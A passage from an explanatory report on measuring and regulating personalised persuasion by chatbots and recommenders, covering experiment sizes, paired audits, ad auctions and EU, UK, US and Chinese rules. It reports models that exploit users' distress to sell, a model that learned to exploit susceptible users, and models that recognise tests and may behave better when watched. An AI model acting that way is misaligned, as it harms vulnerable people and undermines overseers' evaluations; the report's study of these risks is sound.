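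To test accuracy, fact-checkers who don't know which group a text came from compare its claims with the product information. They should count missing drawbacks as well as false statements. Researchers should also compare the results for personalised and generic text, because a model might be accurate with most people but invent evidence for those it classifies as easy to convince.

**Detection.** Before revealing anything, the researchers ask everyone which product the text was promoting. People who guess will be right half the time, so the share who answer correctly overstates the share who noticed. If 60% name the right product and a share d noticed, then d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.6, so d is 20%.

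**Regret after disclosure.** The researchers then explain how the system worked and let people swap products, as in the book-choice experiment. They should count swaps as a share of everyone in a group, because the buyers are no longer a random sample. Suppose 71 of 100 people in a persuasive group buy the promoted product and 12 of them swap it, while 50 of 100 people in a neutral group buy it and 5 swap it. The persuasive system then caused 7 extra regretted purchases per 100 people. Some of these people may be annoyed at the trick rather than unhappy with the product, so asking them again some weeks later would help distinguish the two.

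To measure effects on the most susceptible people, researchers should decide who counts as susceptible before seeing the results, because the people who seem most persuaded will always include some who would have bought the product anyway. Questionnaires predict susceptibility poorly, so it may be better to train a prediction model on a pilot study and test it on new participants.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, so experiments using any of these measures involve small sums and mostly harmless products. A large effect under these conditions is cause for concern, but a small one doesn't prove that the system would be safe for a desperate customer.

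### How many people the experiment needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the share making the choice and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. The 1.96 is the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For a choice near 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25.

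Estimating an interaction as precisely as a difference between two groups takes four times as many people. The estimate combines four groups instead of two, which doubles its variance if the groups stay the same size. Each group must therefore be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups.

| Difference to detect | Simple test, per group | Simple test, total | Interaction, total |
|---|---|---|---|
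| 10 pp | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 5 pp | 1,600 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 1 pp | 40,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |

Detecting the 5-point interaction in the invented example would take 3,200 people in each of the four persuasive groups. The neutral groups can be smaller because nobody needs to estimate their choice rate. With 800 people in each neutral group, the experiment would have 16,000 participants. If about 10% of people regret their choice, comparing one persuasive group with one neutral group could detect a difference of about 3.3 points.

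That is a large experiment but a realistic one, since the *Science* study of political persuasion collected nearly 77,000 responses. Most researchers could not recruit enough people to detect a 1-point interaction, but a platform with millions of users could.

The test would need fewer people if each made several choices. Suppose each participant makes ten choices and one person's answers correlate with each other at 0.1. Ten answers then give about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.3 independent ones, so the four persuasive groups would need about 2,400 people instead of 12,800. But participants may become suspicious as they make more choices, and the researchers could measure detection and regret properly only after the last one.

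Testing for an effect on susceptible people requires even more participants. If they make up a tenth of participants, finding a simple 10-point effect among them requires 4,000 people per group, unless the researchers screen volunteers and recruit more of the susceptible ones.

The same formula shows how small an effect the Google studies could detect. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in total and three conditions each, which works out to about 370 people per condition in each study. Pooling the countries raised that to about 1,120 per condition for each subject, enough to reliably detect differences of about 6 percentage points in an outcome near 50%. Asking the model for manipulative cues often made no significant difference to what people believed or did, but the studies could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points.

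### What simulated users and automated graders can replace

Simulated users are good for finding out what a model will write. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, including ones that would be unethical with real people, such as one in which the model tries to sell tablets to someone in severe distress. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) evaluates whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, which a test can detect without changing anyone's mind.

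Simulated users can't show whether a real person would believe the text, notice its aim or regret the purchase. They can also mislead testers about the model's behaviour. In the Google studies, the model used manipulative cues more often in simulated dialogues than with real participants, probably because the simulated users behaved differently from the real ones.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 that looked for signs of this inside the model. In 43% of transcripts, the signs appeared to be connected to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results of a simulated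 audit would be too reassuring.

Automated graders can replace much of the human reading if people check the graders first. Akbulut and colleagues compared their grader with 5,401 human annotations, and used it only on the policy conversations because they had not validated it on the other subjects.

Even a fairly good grader can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 2% of replies are manipulative, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of all replies, and only 27% of those will be manipulative.

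Comparisons between groups are more robust. If the true rate is 2% for one group and 6% for another, the same grader will flag 6.7% and 10.1%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.4. The comparison is reliable only if the grader makes the same mistakes in both groups. A grader might mistake any mention of a user's worries for an appeal to fear, which would make personalised replies look worse than they are. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample from each group.

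### The same request from different profiles

A cheaper test is a paired audit, in which the tester sends the same request from two user profiles and compares the replies. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they changed one sentence in a customer's message. A paired audit would vary the stored profile instead, because that is where the personal data a company holds about a user would enter.

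Suppose two profiles both ask, "I keep waking at three. Should I try magnesium?" One profile records that the woman is afraid of losing her new job, and the other that she feels secure in it. Everything else is identical. The audit then has four steps:

1. Send the request from each profile many times, since a model's replies vary even when nothing has changed.
2. Change an irrelevant fact, such as the woman's favourite colour, to see how much difference any edit makes.
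3. Repeat the test with neutral instructions and with instructions to promote the tablets.
4. Compare which product the replies recommend, which drawbacks they mention, how many claims are false and how often they play on fear.

If the model recommends the tablets about a quarter of the time, a tester with 1,000 replies per profile could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 percentage points between profiles. Detecting rare behaviour takes more runs. If a tester sees no harmful reply in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 replies with none harmful.

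The choice of profiles matters as much as the number of replies. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no such case 72% of the time, so testers have to include vulnerable profiles deliberately. Histories that real users have agreed to share would be better than invented ones, which a model may recognise as a test.

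Giving people different replies isn't manipulative in itself. A good adviser might tell the anxious woman that one bad night rarely affects work, and not mention this to the other person. It would be more worrying if the system told only the anxious woman that poor sleep gets people fired, or left the side effects out of only her reply. A useful check is to show both replies to people like her and ask whether they would accept the difference.

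The same audit works on a recommender. A tester can give one account an anxious history and another a secure one, count how often each is shown frightening clips about sleep, and compare the gap with the chatbot's. If a chatbot makes frightening claims to 12% of anxious profiles and 4% of secure ones, while a feed shows such clips to 15% and 13%, the feed shows frightening content to more people overall, but the chatbot targets anxious people far more.

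A paired audit measures only what a system shows or writes, so the experiment with people is still necessary. But a developer could run an audit before every release and save the larger experiment for major changes in memory, advertising or training. Outside researchers would need test accounts with editable memories to control what information a chatbot has about a user. They would also need to see the company's instructions to the chatbot to know whether it was instructed to sell something.

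## Which rules cover selected content and which cover generated content

European law requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank posts and to publish an archive of the ads they show, but it requires no similar archive of what a chatbot writes for individual users. Several rules apply to both recommender systems and chatbots because they concern a company's intent or the effect on the user.

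### Rules for feeds and ads

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must state the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling. Every year they must assess the risks their systems pose to elections, health and fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

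These large services must also keep a searchable public archive of ads. Each entry shows the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. The entry stays up until a year after the ad last appeared, and it must not contain personal data about the people who saw it.

Switching to a feed without profiling may do little for people who have used a profiled one for years. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off hardly changed opinions. There is also little public evidence on how well companies reduce the risks from their ads. A European Commission study, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concludes that the Act has so far failed to make these efforts more transparent.

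A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and a notice that gives the sponsor, the amount paid and any targeting. Online advertisers may target people with personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data, including political opinions. Political opinions are especially useful for targeting. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, using a single characteristic such as party affiliation produced the whole gain from targeting. But if a voter asks a chatbot about a party and gets a slanted reply, the regulation probably doesn't apply unless a political actor caused the slant or someone paid for it.

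### The AI Act's harm test

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

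The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has a similar harm test but requires no deceptive technique. Both bans apply to recommenders as well as chatbots, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations. Neither ban depends on whether the system has personal data.

If a chatbot invents a study to sell the sleepless woman €20 worth of magnesium tablets, the technique is deceptive, but losing €20 is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if she took the tablets instead of getting treatment she needed. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try adding up the losses of a million buyers, though a court might not accept this.

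Under ordinary consumer law, a practice can be illegal without causing significant harm. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change what an average consumer buys. It applies whether a person or a program wrote the claim, and the invented study would probably violate it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the most capable models. Companies sign it voluntarily, but the legal duties behind it are binding. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers should assess. The risk is that a model helps someone use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over several turns of conversation, to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

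The code therefore treats personalised targeting as a danger in its own right, but only on a scale far above that of a shop assistant favouring one brand. It also focuses on the model, although a different company may later add a customer database and a sales target, which could change the model's behaviour a great deal.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The extra duties for large services apply to it by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

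ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) leaves open whether the Commission will designate the chat function itself. It suggests that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in the risk assessment anyway, as a system related to search. Snapchat is a precedent for a narrower reading, since the Commission designated its social network but not its private messages.

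The Digital Services Act's bans on manipulative interfaces and on ads that use sensitive data apply to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. Search engines are a separate category, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine means it will need an audit and an ad archive, but the two bans don't obviously apply to it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would close part of that gap. It would replace the 2005 directive and carry over its bans on misleading and aggressive practices. Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide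 turnover in some cases. It is less clear whether a persuasive reply counts as part of an interface's design.

Article 12 would extend the ban on ads that use sensitive data so that it covers all traders. It leaves out the wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured. An advertiser could not use a sleep disorder inferred by software to target the sleepless woman, since that is health data, but Article 12 would not stop the advertiser from targeting her because she fears losing her job.

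The proposal's general test of unfairness might cover that case, because it recognises that any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement can make that person vulnerable. A few bad nights may not be grave enough, however. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances as well as from age or disability. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

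Sibony and colleagues also note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A company could then break the law by manipulating someone into scrolling or chatting for longer, even if that person bought nothing. For features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions, the proposal mainly requires an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners. The month-long trial of warm chatbots supports this criticism, because people liked the warm versions most at the start, when they would have had the least reason to look for a switch.

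The proposal also covers software that makes purchases for people. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. The company offering the software would also have to disclose information, to keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve the seller. A chatbot that recommends tablets but cannot order them seems to fall outside these rules.

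| EU rule | Feeds | Chatbots | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Ranking criteria, option without profiling, risk assessment, ad archive | ChatGPT as a search engine; status of the chat function unsettled | In force; extra duties for ChatGPT by January 2027 |
| Political advertising regulation | Labels, notices and limits on targeting | Ads, but probably not unpaid replies | Applies since October 2025 |
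| AI Act's bans on manipulation | Covered if significant harm is likely | Covered if significant harm is likely | Apply since February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI code | Not its subject | The most capable models | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative interfaces, sensitive data in ads, off switches | The same, plus shopping agents | Proposal |

### Britain, the United States and China

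Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in November that language models create no new data protection requirements for advertising. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) warns that systems may combine conversations with other data to infer things people never disclosed. Companies need to know which inferences influence the choice of ads, including any about sensitive matters. People need to be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompts affected it. If the sleepless woman's questions lead to an ad for anxiety treatment, the company can't avoid responsibility by saying an automated system made the inference.

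In the United States, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices applies to chatbots, and some states have added narrower rules. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Both laws address deception about whether the user is talking to a machine, but a chatbot that discloses this can still have a sales target the user doesn't know about.

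Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals more directly with personalised selling. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the ad and the sponsor. With narrow exceptions, the company may not use what people type to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The chatbot can still use what they type to help them.

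China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics, and must not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like chatbots. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also barred companies from making dependence a design goal.

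### Ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers to some users of its free and cheapest paid plans. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how the system worked in May. Advertisers wrote the ads, and an auction weighed each bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation. A user's past chats and reactions to ads could also affect which ads they saw.

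In a simplified auction with invented numbers, a tablet maker bids $2.00 per click and a sleep course bids $1.50. The system multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance, 0.5 for the tablets and 0.8 for the course. The course wins with a score of 1.20 to 1.00, and it pays $1.25 per click (1.00 / 0.8), just enough to match the tablets' score. The system selects an existing ad and places it under a newly written answer, so an archive can record the ad in the usual way.

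Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, mixes the two more closely. In May, PPC Land described a paid listing for a coffee maker in the middle of a list of recommendations, with the same layout as the unpaid entries except for a small "Sponsored" tag. Google had just announced new formats for AI Mode, which PPC Land describes as ads generated to fit the query and the surrounding answer. If the wording differs for each person, an archive of finished ads will have trouble recording every version.

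Both companies say that ads don't influence their answers. Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of any major service selling space inside the generated text. But advertisers can influence an answer in other ways, which a "Sponsored" tag doesn't reveal. Dzhingarov (2026), in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI*, points out that a chatbot may draw on an article that a company paid for. The label disclosing the payment usually sits outside the main text, so it can disappear when the chatbot summarises the article. The advertiser, the publisher and the AI company may all have followed the law.

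A seller can also rewrite its product descriptions to make chatbots recommend them more often, and an AI company can favour its own products. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence: mentioning a product, framing the information, steering what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. Labels work best for the first. The researchers define influence as a difference between two probabilities for the same user and situation:

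influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

Suppose a chatbot recommends magnesium tablets in 45% of its replies when it has a sales instruction and in 30% when it doesn't. The instruction raises the rate by 15 percentage points, but no single reply shows this, because the chatbot would often have recommended the tablets anyway. Measuring the effect requires comparing replies with and without the instruction, so even a complete archive of the replies given with it would not be enough.

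### Limits on personal data

Restricting personal data would probably do little to reduce how much chatbots persuade people on average. In the largest political experiment, personal data added 0.43 points to an average effect of about 9 points. People also reveal a lot during a conversation, so a chatbot without a stored profile can still learn that someone has a new job or dislikes taking pills.

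The better argument for limits is that average results can miss effects on particular people. In the customer-service tests by Jiang and colleagues, 12 of 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote an option. The customers had mentioned these troubles in their messages, so a ban on stored profiles would have made no difference. A limit on how companies use information, whatever its source, would have covered these cases. Utah's law takes this approach for mental health chatbots.

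Limits on use also avoid making advice worse. A chatbot that can't take the sleepless woman's late coffee into account will give her worse advice, and she may gain nothing in return if the company has no sales target.

### Disclosure

Pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched messages in Carrella and colleagues' 2025 study of microtargeting, so disclosure alone may do little. Readers who know why they are seeing a message still have to judge its argument, and the warning contains no counterargument. Labels on sponsored books and a notice about a bank's financial interest did not clearly protect people either.

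All these notices say that someone wants to influence the reader. A notice might help more if it said what the answer leaves out, for example that the assistant earns a commission on one product and that a cheaper one meets the same needs. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

Disclosure can still help regulators and other software. Dzhingarov proposes that paid-for articles carry a standard label in the page's code as well as in its design. A chatbot could then discount the article or pass the label on. This seems worth doing because it takes little effort, but it only works if publishers are honest and AI companies choose to read the label. It also wouldn't reveal a sales instruction given to the chatbot itself.

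### Separating advice from selling

The evidence is stronger for keeping sales goals out of a chatbot's answers. In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books far less often when the chatbot showed ordinary catalogue text than when it wrote a sales pitch. A company could still earn money from ads, as long as the system that writes the answers isn't set up to promote them.

Removing sales instructions from the prompt may not be enough to keep advertising from influencing a model's answers. If a company trains its model to increase advertising revenue, the model could learn to mention magnesium because makers of magnesium tablets pay well for ads beside such answers, even though nobody instructed it to sell tablets. A rule separating advertising from answers therefore has to cover training rewards as well as prompts. It should also cover the company's own products, which the company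 can promote without an advertiser paying it.

OpenAI's more expensive plans have no ads, so an auditor could partly test whether advertising affects recommendations by sending the same questions to accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. The accounts would need to use the same model and settings, or the differences might have nothing to do with advertising. Identical answers wouldn't prove that the model is neutral, since training could have influenced both sets of answers.

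Layout also matters because a paid listing in the middle of an answer may gain credibility from the recommendations around it, even if payment had no effect on the text. Ads are easier to tell apart from the answer when they are placed below it.

### Logs and private text

The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request data from large services to study systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, this will include OpenAI. Other researchers can get data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but not private conversations.

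An ad archive works because many people see the same ad, so a single entry lets anyone read and challenge what they all saw. If a chatbot writes a different pitch for each of a million people, the archive needs a million entries, and those entries would also describe the people who received them. Leaving out personal data, as the law now requires, would remove the details an auditor needs to see whether a pitch played on someone's fears.

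Removing names would not solve the problem, because four ordinary details can be enough to identify someone. Suppose the sleepless woman lives in a city of 500,000 people. If one person in 50 started a new job in spring, that leaves 10,000. If one in 20 of them often wakes at 3 a.m., 500 remain, and if one in ten of those dislikes pills, 50 remain. Her occupation might then be enough to identify her. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated.

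Letting only auditors read the logs reduces the risk, but many people's conversations would still have to be stored and searched. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user and the chatbot exploits 5% of those users, so that one conversation in 6,000 is harmful. An auditor would have to read about 18,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. With test accounts that have vulnerable profiles, about 60 conversations would be enough, and no real user would lose any privacy.

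Auditors should therefore start with test accounts, then use real logs to check whether the chatbot treats users the way it treats testers. People could donate their conversations, or auditors could read a small sample and delete it afterwards. Companies could also keep a long-term record of the standing instructions, sponsors, model versions and training rewards, which mostly concern the company and not its users. A public archive could include ads written for groups above a minimum size, such as 1,000 people.

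Auditors also need to know that nobody has edited the logs. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has asked companies about tamper-evident records. In a common design, software computes a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes every later code. A regulator could hold the codes without seeing the conversations. This makes later edits detectable, but it can't show that the company recorded everything.

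### Rules on aims or rules on personalisation

The experiments support regulating aims and outcomes. Changing only which fund a chatbot promoted had a large effect on people's choices, while most experiments that changed only the personal data found small or uncertain gains. A rule against secretly steering people towards a worse product would also cover both technologies, so a company couldn't escape it by replacing a ranked list with a written answer. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay from early 2026, blames the priorities of the companies that own the systems rather than the technology.

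Aims can be hard to identify, though. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model trained to earn users' approval learned to exploit a susceptible 2% of users without being told to. Regulators therefore also need to look at outcomes such as regretted purchases, and companies should report these separately for groups likely to be vulnerable.

Personalisation can weaken enforcement, which is a reason for special rules even if personalised messages are no more persuasive on average. If a company makes the same false claim to a million people, some of them will be doctors, journalists or competitors, and their complaints will all concern the same text. But if a chatbot makes a different false claim to each person, every complaint concerns a text that nobody else has seen. A system that learns who is unlikely to object could avoid most complaints.

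Experiments that gave older models a few demographic facts also can't rule out larger effects from years of stored conversations. But a general ban on personalisation would prevent much useful advice to stop a smaller number of abuses. A narrower rule would let companies use personal details to help people but forbid them from using signs of illness, distress or money trouble to choose or word a sales pitch. It should apply whether those signs come from a stored profile or the user's last message, and equally to a feed that picks frightening ads for anxious people.
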